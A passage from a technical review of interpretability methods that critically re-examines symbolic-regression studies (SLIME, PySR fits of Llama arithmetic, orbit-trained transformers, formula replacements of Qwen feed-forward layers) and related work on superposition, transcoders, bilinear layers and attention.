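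Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on six classification and two regression data sets. They trained an MLP on each, picked five inputs at random, and tested both kinds of formula on 500 fresh points around each input. They report that SLIME did better on every measure. The averages below come from their results for 30 classification inputs and 10 regression inputs. Lower values are better for every measure except R².

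| Measure | LIME | SLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the model's probabilities at the input itself | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Cross-entropy in the neighbourhood | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Mean absolute error in the neighbourhood (regression) | 2.40 | 0.33 |
| R² in the neighbourhood (regression) | −28.2 | 0.17 |

Cross-entropy penalises a formula for giving a low probability to the class that the model favours. SLIME and LIME come out close on this measure because of one input from Adult, a set of census records, where SLIME scored 15.94 and LIME 1.17. A formula would score about 15.94 if it gave the model's answer a probability of one in eight million. Over the five Adult inputs, SLIME's average cross-entropy was 3.72, compared with 0.69 for LIME. SLIME's formula for the one input was nearly right at the input itself, with a divergence of 0.04 compared with 0.38 for LIME. But the formula is the reciprocal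 of a sum of products, so it can become very large or change sign a short distance away, and it need not stay between 0 and 1 as a probability must. With all its variables at zero, it gives 4.1.

The regression results need a different caution. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the formula does no better than a constant equal to the model's average output. On California Housing, a set of house prices by district, SLIME's five scores were −0.18, −0.17, −0.07, 0.21 and 0.81, so three of the five formulas were worse than a constant. One of these three was

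−0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅

where x₀ is the median income in a district, x₂ the average number of rooms and x₅ the average number of people per household. Income per person is a sensible thing for a price to depend on, and the same ratio appears in two of the other formulas. A reader could easily accept this formula as an explanation, although its R² is −0.17.

LIME's scores on the same inputs ranged from −6.64 to −74.08. A constant is a linear formula, so a linear fit to the right neighbourhood should score about zero or better. Tan and colleagues ran the LIME library on its default settings, so LIME probably fitted a much wider neighbourhood than the one they tested. If so, much of SLIME's advantage in regression comes from this mismatch rather than its more flexible formulas.

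### Arithmetic in a small language model

Tan and colleagues also distilled the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They put numbers into a written question, extracted a number from the model's reply, and gave PySR the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs. The tasks were adding two numbers, multiplying two numbers, counting the 1s in a string of 1s and 0s, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A notebook, SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, shows the code and the full Pareto fronts. It uses 50 pairs of numbers below 1,000, 25 strings and 50 temperatures from −20 to 199 °C. PySR selected these formulas:

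| Task | Exact rule | Selected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | x₀ + x₁·(1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − 0.00013·(x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))) |
| Multiplication | x₀x₁ | x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)) |
| Counting | x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 29 nodes, with seven fitted constants |
| Temperature | 1.8x + 32 | x·(1.68 + 1/(x − 168.86) + 1/(x − 129.65) + 1/(x − 51.87)) + 32.11 |

Tan and colleagues write that the correct formula was on the front for every task except counting, though PySR did not select it. They conclude that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors. The fronts in the notebook suggest a few isolated errors instead.

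In one run on the addition data, the front included x₀ + x₁, with a mean squared error of 8,858, and x₀ + x₁ + 1/(0.854 − 0.0124x₀), with an error of 1,657. The extra fraction is small except near x₀ = 69, where it is about −598. It reduces the total squared error over the 50 sums by about 360,000, or 600². A single answer that was 600 too low, on a sum with x₀ = 69, would account for this reduction, suggesting that the longer formula is the correct rule plus a term that fits one mistake.

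PySR did not choose x₀ + x₁ because the formula's loss was more than 1.5 times the lowest loss, the default limit. A few large errors can push a formula past this limit, because squaring makes them dominate the loss. In the run whose formula the paper prints, PySR would have chosen x₀ + x₁ by score alone, since it scored 1.42 and the formula PySR chose scored 0.11.

The formula for multiplication contains a similar patch. For most whole numbers x₀, 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀) is close to zero, and the formula is nearly x₀x₁. But when x₀ is 933, sin x₀ is 0.053 and the denominator is almost zero. With the unrounded constants, the formula then multiplies x₁ by roughly 1 instead of 933. The sine gives the search a simple way to single out one whole number, and is not evidence of anything periodic in the model.

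The temperature formula printed in the paper differs from the one in the notebook. At 30 °C, where the right answer is 86, the printed formula gives 32.4 and the notebook's gives 80.6. The printed formula lacks the notebook's term 1.68x, and its constant, 33.79, is exactly 32.11 + 1.68, so somebody probably lost the x while shortening the formula. The printed formula is therefore no evidence about the model. A reader could have found the mistake by substituting one familiar temperature. The notebook's front does not contain the correct rule either, since its straight line is 2.08x + 19.07.

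Some of the mistakes may come from the code that read the model's replies, because the sealed function that PySR fitted included both the model and that code. In a trial at 30 °C, the model wrote out the conversion and correctly got 86, but did not box the answer as requested. In such cases the notebook's code takes the first number directly after an equals sign, which here was 54, from the step F = 54 + 32. The largest error in the temperature data could have the same cause. At 169 °C, where the right answer is 336, the selected formula gives 1,544, which is close to 1,521, the result of the intermediate step 9 × 169.

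Counting is the only task the model seems to be bad at. In the notebook's trial, it found four 1s in 000101. Tan and colleagues describe the strings as six digits long, but the notebook generates strings of four, and the selected formula has four variables. There are only 16 such strings, so listing the model's answer for each would describe its behaviour completely and be easier to read than the formula. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to theorems about what transformers with limited numerical precision can count, but those theorems concern inputs of any length and do not rule out a transformer that counts to four.

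### How language models add

Studies of how models do arithmetic internally help explain why a single formula fits so badly. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises several of these studies. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent numbers with waves of different frequencies. The feed-forward layers use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers use fast waves to work out remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark then showed that the representations of numbers lie on a helix, and that a model adds a and b by combining the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They also found that this structure plays a causal part in the addition.

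A helix combines a straight line with a circle. With a period of 10, for example, the number n could have the coordinates

n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)

The first coordinate gives the size of n, and the other two give its last digit as a position on a circle. To add 37 and 45, a model could use the first coordinate to estimate that the sum is near 80. On the circle, 7 tenths of a turn plus 5 tenths is 1.2 turns, which ends at the position for 2. The number nearest 80 that ends in 2 is 82. This method gives the exact sum even if the size estimate and the position on the circle are both slightly off.

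When both parts work, the output is a + b, and a formula fitted to the outputs doesn't show the circle. When one fails, a digit can be wrong. *Close enough?* describes a similar explanation for errors in long sums, in which noise pushes a carry over a digit boundary, so a digit is off by one. The notebook has an error of this form, where the model answered 1,445 instead of 1,345 for 972 + 373. Such errors make the output jump suddenly as a and b change. The formulas in Tan and colleagues' search vary smoothly except at their poles, so poles are the main way to imitate a jump. The search also allowed only a single variable or constant inside a sine, so it could use sin x₀ but not sin(0.628x₀), which has the period of 10 needed for last digits.

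Other work finds less order inside the models. *Close enough?* cites evidence that some models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they store a three-digit number as one token. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites Nikankin and colleagues (2024) as finding that a model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb. The mechanism also depends on the model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the way the text is split into tokens determines whether the wave structure appears at all. Researchers made all these findings by looking inside the models, and could hardly have distinguished one mechanism from another using the outputs alone.

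### Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits well has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets that did not affect one another. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The transformer predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999.

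Predicting positions doesn't require the network to output a force, so the researchers trained it further on the true forces in 9,000 systems with one planet each. For 1,000 test systems, they provided the force at two moments and had the network predict it at others. They then used PySR to search for a formula that gave the predicted force in terms of the two masses and the distance r between them. They ran the search five times, each on a different random sample of 1,000 predictions.

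| Sample | Fitted law, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The correct law is m₁m₂/r². As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from this predictor's outputs in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it closely enough.

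Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this. All five samples came from the same trained network and the same pool of test systems, so the formulas may differ only because the search responds differently to each random sample. Three of the formulas don't include distance. The expressions cos(cos(…)) and cos(sin(…)) always stay between 0.54 and 1, while the true forces in such systems can differ by a factor of more than a billion. PySR more likely failed to find a short formula for the predictions than found five laws.

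The control also had an easier task than the transformer because it was given the planet's mass, which an orbit hardly reveals, as with Saturn's moon Phoebe. The two known forces per test system only partly offset this advantage. However, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal the masses, and the fitted law, m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

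In their main test, which did not involve fitting formulas, they trained copies of the transformer on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have made similar predictions for similar physical states. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. This is stronger evidence than the odd formulas that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

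Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why, and the first cause they identified was the division of coordinates into bins. Each bin starts training as an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best weighted sum of a token's vector entries predicted its coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents the planet's position this imprecisely will have trouble computing its distance from the sun, let alone 1/r².

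Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. It then predicted orbits better than versions with bins, but it still did not represent forces precisely. The missing ingredient was a limit on how much of the past the network could see. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion approximately follows

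next position = 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

With only two positions to work from, the network practically has to compute the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did. The researchers tested for both by looking for weighted sums of internal values that matched known quantities:

| Positions visible | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
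|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions was also more accurate over long predictions, because fitting a whole curve averages out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse over the force law. An ellipse is also a compact law, but Vafa and colleagues' search could not have found it, because the only variables in the search were the masses and the distance.

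The experiment by Liu and colleagues is simpler than the original because all their planets orbit a sun of the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varies by a factor of ten, so a network would need at least three positions to work out the strength of the pull on a planet. Two positions give only its velocity. Liu and colleagues also did not extract a formula. Their test requires knowing in advance which quantity to look for, and they suggest symbolic regression on the network's internal values as a next step. Still, as with the graph networks, the restrictions on the network determined which law it learned.

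### Testing a formula fitted to outputs

Because the model can supply new test data, there is little reason to judge a formula only on the points used to fit it. The SLIME comparison used fresh points, which revealed the failures on Adult and California Housing. But the arithmetic notebook fitted and scored its formulas on the same inputs.

Repeating the search takes even less effort, since it needs no new queries. Two runs in the notebook on the same 50 sums produced different formulas with similar losses, 916 and 1,009. For 70 + 500, which is next to the patch at 69, one formula gives 447 and the other gives −2,460, so at least one must be far from the model's answer, whatever that answer is. If several runs agree on part of a formula, such as x₀ + x₁, and disagree on the rest, only the shared part is worth interpreting. Vafa and colleagues repeated their search and found different laws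 for different samples, which is the best reason not to treat the individual laws as physics.

Testing a formula on inputs outside the original range shows whether it has captured a rule or only a trend. The addition formula in the paper includes a small term in x₁² that hardly matters below 1,000 but lowers the result for 5,000 + 5,000 to about 7,139. Comparing this result with the model's actual answer would show whether the term describes the model or just the sample. The same test shows how far from the chosen input a local formula from SLIME still holds.

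A long formula should also have to beat the simplest reasonable candidate on a measure that suits the task. For a local explanation, that candidate may be a constant or a properly fitted linear formula, and for addition it is x₀ + x₁. The patched formula has a lower mean squared error here, but the plain sum would reproduce more answers exactly. For 400 + 300, the paper's formula gives 711. If the model gets most sums right, as Tan and colleagues believe, x₀ + x₁ predicts most of its answers exactly, and a short list of the model's mistakes would complete the description.

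## Replacing the feed-forward layers of a language model

A language model's feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, so researchers can record each layer's inputs and outputs and search for formulas, as they did with the edge function of a particle network. Tan and colleagues did this for all 28 feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, mainly to make the model faster.

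### The Qwen experiment

A feed-forward layer in this model maps a vector x of 1,536 numbers to another vector of the same length:

output = P · ( SiLU(Vx) ⊙ Wx )

The matrices V and W each turn the 1,536 numbers into 8,960. SiLU is the smooth function that KANs also use, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. P then turns the 8,960 products back into 1,536 numbers. Together, the three matrices contain about 41 million weights. This design, SwiGLU, is common in current models.

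There are too many possible formulas in 1,536 variables to search, so Tan and colleagues first compressed the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a large sample of vectors, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. If two entries always rise and fall together, for example, one component can represent both. A vector can then be described by its positions along the first few components. Multiplying each position by its component's direction, adding the results and adding back the average gives an approximate copy of the vector.

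The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers ran the model on about 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and recorded the input and output vectors of each layer.
2. They used PCA to reduce each input to 32 numbers and each output to 8.
3. For each layer, they gave PySR 6,000 random samples and searched for eight formulas, one per output component, in up to 32 variables. The operators were addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and the exponential.
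4. They replaced the layer with the compression, the eight formulas and the expansion back to 1,536 numbers. This takes about 65,000 stored numbers plus the formulas, instead of 41 million weights.
5. They ranked the layers by how much each replacement raised perplexity on separate validation text, then replaced more and more layers, starting with the least harmful, and measured the effect on test text.

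They also ran two controls. In one, they compressed the input and output in the same way but kept the original layer in between. In the other, they skipped the layer. The table gives the rise in perplexity from the unchanged model's 10.79.

| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression alone | Skipping | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
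| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

Skipping one layer raises perplexity by 0.565, and replacing it with formulas raises perplexity by 0.444, so the formulas recover (0.565 − 0.444)/0.565, or 21%, of the layer's contribution. For seven layers, they recover 31%, or 25% when measured by the logarithm of perplexity. Skipping a layer speeds the model up at least as much as replacing it, so the speedup comes from removing the layer.

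The controls leave some doubt about even this share. PCA adds the layer's average output back at every position, and Tan and colleagues did not test whether a constant vector alone could recover part of the same fifth. They also describe skipping as replacing the layer with an identity function. Taken literally, this adds a copy of the layer's input to the residual stream, which could do more or less damage than leaving the layer out.

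The share recovered also depends on which layers are replaced. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers replaced layers 7, 14 and 21, chosen only because they were evenly spaced. The formulas raised perplexity by 3.14, while skipping the same layers raised it by 6.97, so the formulas recovered 55% of the increase from skipping. The later ranking favours layers that the model hardly needs, which probably leaves the formulas less to recover.

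Some layers could not be replaced. On the validation text, the formulas for layer 0 raised perplexity by about 107, and those for layer 1 by about 1,982. Compression alone raised it by 90 at layer 0, which was most of the increase, but by only 4.8 at layer 1, where the formulas caused nearly all of it. This was probably because a 1/x or an exponential produced enormous numbers for a few unusual inputs. Replacing the last layer raised perplexity by 6.3, and replacing each of the other 25 raised it by between 0.44 and 1.26.

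Perplexity also rises faster than the number of layers replaced. Replacing the seven best layers one at a time raises it by a total of 3.2 on the validation text, but replacing them together raises it by 6.4 on the test text. For the ten best layers, the figures are 4.9 and 19.7. Tan and colleagues fitted each layer's formulas with the rest of the model intact, so replacing an earlier layer gives the later formulas inputs unlike those they were fitted to. They suggest fine-tuning the remaining weights after the replacement, which helped in their experiment with the Lorenz system.

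### Comparing the hybrids with other small models

Tan and colleagues report that the hybrids with one to seven replaced layers lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Their measurements support this only for the hybrids with one to four replaced layers.

| Model | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unchanged | 10.79 | 4,719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, four layers replaced | 13.34 | 5,181 |
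| Qwen2.5-1.5B, five layers replaced | 14.21 | 5,302 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven layers replaced | 17.17 | 5,578 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.21 | 6,048 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 14.80 | 6,873 |

Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity as the five-layer hybrid and is 14% faster. Both Llama-3.2-1B and TinyLlama are faster and have lower perplexity than the six- and seven-layer hybrids.

However, perplexity is an average per token, and models from different families split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both have a perplexity of 14.21, or 3.83 bits per token, on a 1,000-byte passage. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model needs 0.96 bits per byte and the second only 0.77, so the second predicts the text better. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving results in bits per byte. Without such figures, nobody can say exactly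 how the hybrids compare with Llama, although the comparison with the unchanged Qwen model is sound.

The comparison has two further limits. The researchers fitted the compression and the formulas to text from the same collection as the test text, an advantage the other models did not have. They also timed the models without the cache that normally saves a model from reprocessing earlier text, so the speed gains may differ when a model is writing an answer.

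### Whether compression or the formula is the limit

Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the compression rather than the formulas. The results for single layers support this, since on 24 of the 28 layers the increase in perplexity with the formulas was within 0.07 of the increase with compression alone. PySR's eight formulas can therefore usually replace the original layer once the vectors are compressed.

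But compression had already removed most of what the layer does. For the best layer, compression alone recovers 20% of the layer's contribution, and the formulas only had to reproduce that 20%. The rest depends on the 1,504 input dimensions and 1,528 output dimensions that were discarded, where nobody searched for a formula. The discarded part may be simple, in which case a better compression would solve the problem, or it may consist of thousands of special cases with no short description. The experiment can't show which.

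With seven layers replaced, the formulas do much better than the original layers between the same compressions, so the damage from compression alone isn't a lower limit. The original layers do worse possibly because they receive approximate vectors unlike any in their training, and their errors build up from layer to layer. Keeping more output components doesn't reliably help. With the number of input components fixed, perplexity first fell and then rose as the researchers kept more outputs.

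A linear map that keeps all 1,536 dimensions would be a useful control. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted such maps to single feed-forward layers in older models. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by 1.6–2.5%, compared with 4.1% for the best set of formulas in Qwen. Layers in the Pythia models were harder to replace. The least harmful replacement raised perplexity by 8.6% in the smallest model and 1.9% in the largest, where replacing layer 0 raised it by 513%. The models and texts differ from those in the Qwen experiment, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of what PCA discards in a middle layer could be close to linear.

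A linear map at Qwen's width has about 2.4 million coefficients, far fewer than 41 million but still much too many to read. The nonlinear remainder may be harder to describe. Balogh looked for tokens that consistently needed the original layer and found no stable list. Each token's need for that layer in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no correlation (0.04) with its need in another. The need depended on context, so a short rule based on the current word would not capture it.

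### Superposition

PCA works well if a few directions contain most of what matters. The main reason to doubt that this is true of language models is superposition, in which a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as whether it is in French or whether a statement is negated. Superposition works as long as few features are active at the same position.

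Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction. If only A is active, the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both active, the results after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are weaker but still identify the right features. If all three are active, their directions cancel, so the vector is zero.

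Neither the coordinates nor the principal components are the right variables here. The first coordinate is A − (B + C)/2, which mixes all three features. Keeping only that coordinate would make B and C indistinguishable, since both would give −0.5. If the features are independent and equally common and strong, the vectors vary equally in every direction, so PCA's choice of directions is arbitrary. PCA also can't return more than two components for the three features.

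Another disadvantage of PCA in a real model is that it ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. A feature that appears at one position in 10,000 adds little variation but may determine the next word when it appears. Thirty-two components will therefore mostly describe common features, and even a short formula in those components may have meaningless variables.

### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

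A sparse dictionary is a long list of candidate feature directions, with the property that a few of them add up to a good approximation of any vector in the model. The usual way to learn one is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network with one very wide hidden layer that copies its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared autoencoders with transcoders, which have the same basic form:

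f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ gives each feature in the dictionary a strength, TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ adds up the corresponding directions. An autoencoder for a feed-forward layer is trained to copy the layer's output, while a transcoder is trained to predict the output from the layer's input, which makes it a surrogate for the layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model whose true features are known by design. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its directions matched the true ones much more closely.

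Paulo and colleagues trained transcoders with 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 entries. As few as 32 features are active at any one position, so the surrogate there is a sum of 32 simple terms. But the complete formula includes all 32,768 features and about 50 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the layer it replaces. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses even larger transcoders for Qwen-3, with 163,840 features per layer.

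Replacing one layer with a transcoder raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 1.23%. Adding a linear map from input to output, which Paulo and colleagues call a skip transcoder, reduced this to 0.73%. Skip transcoders raised the loss of Llama 3.2 1B by 1.00% and of Gemma 2 2B by 0.53%. A small increase does not show that a replacement reproduces the layer well, because removing the layer may also raise the loss only slightly. In Qwen, the best set of formulas raises the loss by 1.7%, while skipping the layer raises it by only 2.1%. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) makes a more informative comparison with earlier stages of training, and reports that Pythia-160M with one transcoder in place predicts text about as well as it did after a quarter of its training.

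The damage is much greater when researchers replace every feed-forward layer. *Circuit Tracing*, a study of how language models arrive at their outputs, uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model with these transcoders in place of all its feed-forward layers has the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of prompts. To draw attribution graphs, researchers make the replacement match the original exactly on a particular prompt by reusing the original attention weights and adding corrections for the remaining errors. These corrections hold only for that prompt.

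Better variables also don't guarantee a description that people can use. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each of the 32,768 features in one transcoder. Using only the explanations and the text, another language model then predicted how active each feature would be. When the researchers put these predictions into Pythia-160M, the loss rose about as much as when they set the transcoder's output to zero.

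Most explanations were too vague about when a feature should be inactive. They correctly ruled out a feature in about 80% of the cases where it was inactive. With 32,768 features, the remaining 20% amounts to about 6,500 false alarms at each position, compared with 32 features that are active. Correctly ruling out inactive features 99% of the time would still leave more than 300 false alarms.

A transcoder's features may also be no better a description of the layer than the layer's own neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, these copies typically accounted for around half of all feature activity in the later layers. The other features were less stable between training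 runs. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, only 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a surrogate from the layer's own neurons by keeping only the 50 or so most active at each position and training a linear map to correct the result. It reproduced the layer's output vector less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original, so part of what a transcoder reproduces has little effect on predictions. Transcoders were better at capturing very specific concepts. For 76% of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, but almost no neurons did.

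A single direction may also be too simple a unit for describing features. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that features with several dimensions are common in language models. The helix that represents numbers is one example, because no single direction in it gives the last digit.

### Layers that are polynomials by design

Researchers can avoid the search for a formula by building the model from layers that already have a suitable form. A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU:

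output = P · ( Vx ⊙ Wx )

Each entry of Vx and Wx is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each output is a sum of products of two inputs, which makes it a quadratic polynomial. For example, (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) equals 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂². The coefficients can be calculated exactly from the weights, without sample data.

At Qwen's width, such a polynomial has about 1.2 million coefficients for each of the 1,536 outputs, so writing it out is no help. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, instead rewrite the polynomial for a chosen output as a weighted sum of squares:

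output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The v's are directions at right angles to one another, called eigenvectors, and the λ's are numbers called eigenvalues. If most of the λ's are small, a few terms give a good approximation.

Their clearest example comes from a model with six layers that they trained on children's stories. One output feature makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It becomes active when the current word is a negation such as "not" and features from earlier layers favour negative words. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. If they were exactly opposite, the two squares would combine into a single product:

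(v₁·x)² − (v₂·x)² = ((v₁ + v₂)·x) · ((v₁ − v₂)·x)

A product of this kind fits the feature's behaviour because it is large only when both factors are large, and here one factor would measure negation and the other sentiment. The two-term formula has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity, so it explains less than half of the variation. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

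In larger models, with up to 335 million parameters, two terms gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. This correlation was calculated only over positions where the feature was active, and it doesn't measure how well the model would predict text if all its features were computed with such formulas. The result also depends on the dictionary that supplied the features. Training one dictionary 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. A feature that seems to have no short formula may just come from a poorly trained dictionary.

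Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers. With the same amount of data, the bilinear version of a small model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the SwiGLU version. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes models with 500 million parameters whose attention heads were also polynomial. These models needed about 4% more data to match ordinary ones, though the author estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

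Researchers can also convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama-1.1B during 120 million tokens of further training, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training, a rise of about 5% in perplexity. Replacing a single layer of Qwen with formulas raised the loss nearly as much. The comparison favours TinyLlama, which kept all its weights and could adapt to the change, but it suggests that the size of the formulas does more damage than their polynomial form.

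In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive approximations without retraining the network. Their formula computes the best linear or quadratic fit from the network's weights and the average and spread of its inputs, assuming the inputs follow a normal distribution. The quadratic fits explained over 95% of the variation in one network's outputs, but that network classified handwritten digits rather than modeling language. Even for that network, the exact quadratic solution for realistic inputs took too much computation, so they finished the fit by training.

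Polynomials also make fidelity easier to check. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) computes a similarity score from the weights of two polynomial networks. The score is exactly 1 only if the networks compute the same function for every input, apart from a positive constant factor. In one test, the researchers trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in an image. Comparing outputs on ordinary images did not reveal the change, but the score did. A score just below 1 is weaker evidence of fidelity, because it averages over normally distributed inputs and does not limit the largest error.

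Stacking the layers makes the complete polynomial far too large to write out. Each bilinear layer can double the degree, so 28 of them could reach degree 2²⁸, or about 268 million, even without attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore compute the score layer by layer, without constructing the whole polynomial. Their largest test on language used a transformer with two attention layers.

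## Why attention does not reduce to a short formula

Tan and colleagues replaced only Qwen's feed-forward layers and kept its attention heads. A formula for a feed-forward layer has a fixed set of inputs, but an attention head takes input from every position up to the current one, and the weight it gives to each position depends on all the others.

### One attention head in full

Let xᵢ be the vector that a head reads at position i. Three matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value:

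qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The score between the current position i and a position j is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Softmax turns the scores into weights, where m runs over all positions up to i:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the result back into the residual stream:

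outputᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these steps separate into two parts. The product W_O W_V determines what the head copies from a position, and W_Qᵀ W_K determines where it copies from. The first part needs no search for a formula because it is already linear. If the weights aᵢⱼ are known, the output is a weighted sum with fixed coefficients. The difficulty is in finding a formula for the weights.

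Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now add a token with a score of 3. Its exponential is 20.09, the total rises to 31.19, and the first token's weight falls to 0.237, although its own score has not changed.

### What makes the weights hard to write down

The score compares two long vectors, which at Qwen's width together contain 3,072 numbers. Its exact formula is a sum of d products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of one vector's entries by a weighted sum of the other's. Elhage and colleagues give 64 and 128 as common values of d. As with bilinear layers, the formula is simple in form but long, so it becomes readable only if a few directions account for most of the score.

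In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compared keys that shared a chosen feature with the query to keys that did not, and counted the directions that accounted for the difference. In Llama 3.1-8B, heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a mixed list used one direction per category. Heads that match an object to its box after sentences like "the jam is in box Z" used two or three directions for the object's place in the list and usually nine or ten for its identity. When the researchers swapped both components between the keys of two boxes, most, but not all, of the attention moved from one box to the other. The method works only for features that somebody has thought of beforehand.

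The number of inputs grows with the text. At position 1,000, a head in Qwen reads 1,000 vectors, or about 1.5 million numbers, and an expression tree has a fixed number of leaves. The particle networks had a similar problem with varying numbers of neighbours and solved it by adding up messages. Attention allows the same trick, because the weighted average is a ratio of two sums:

Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

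A researcher could therefore look for one formula for the score of a pair of positions and use the sums to handle texts of any length. The formula would still have to compare two long vectors. Accuracy would also matter more, because an error of 1 in a score multiplies its exponential by 2.72.

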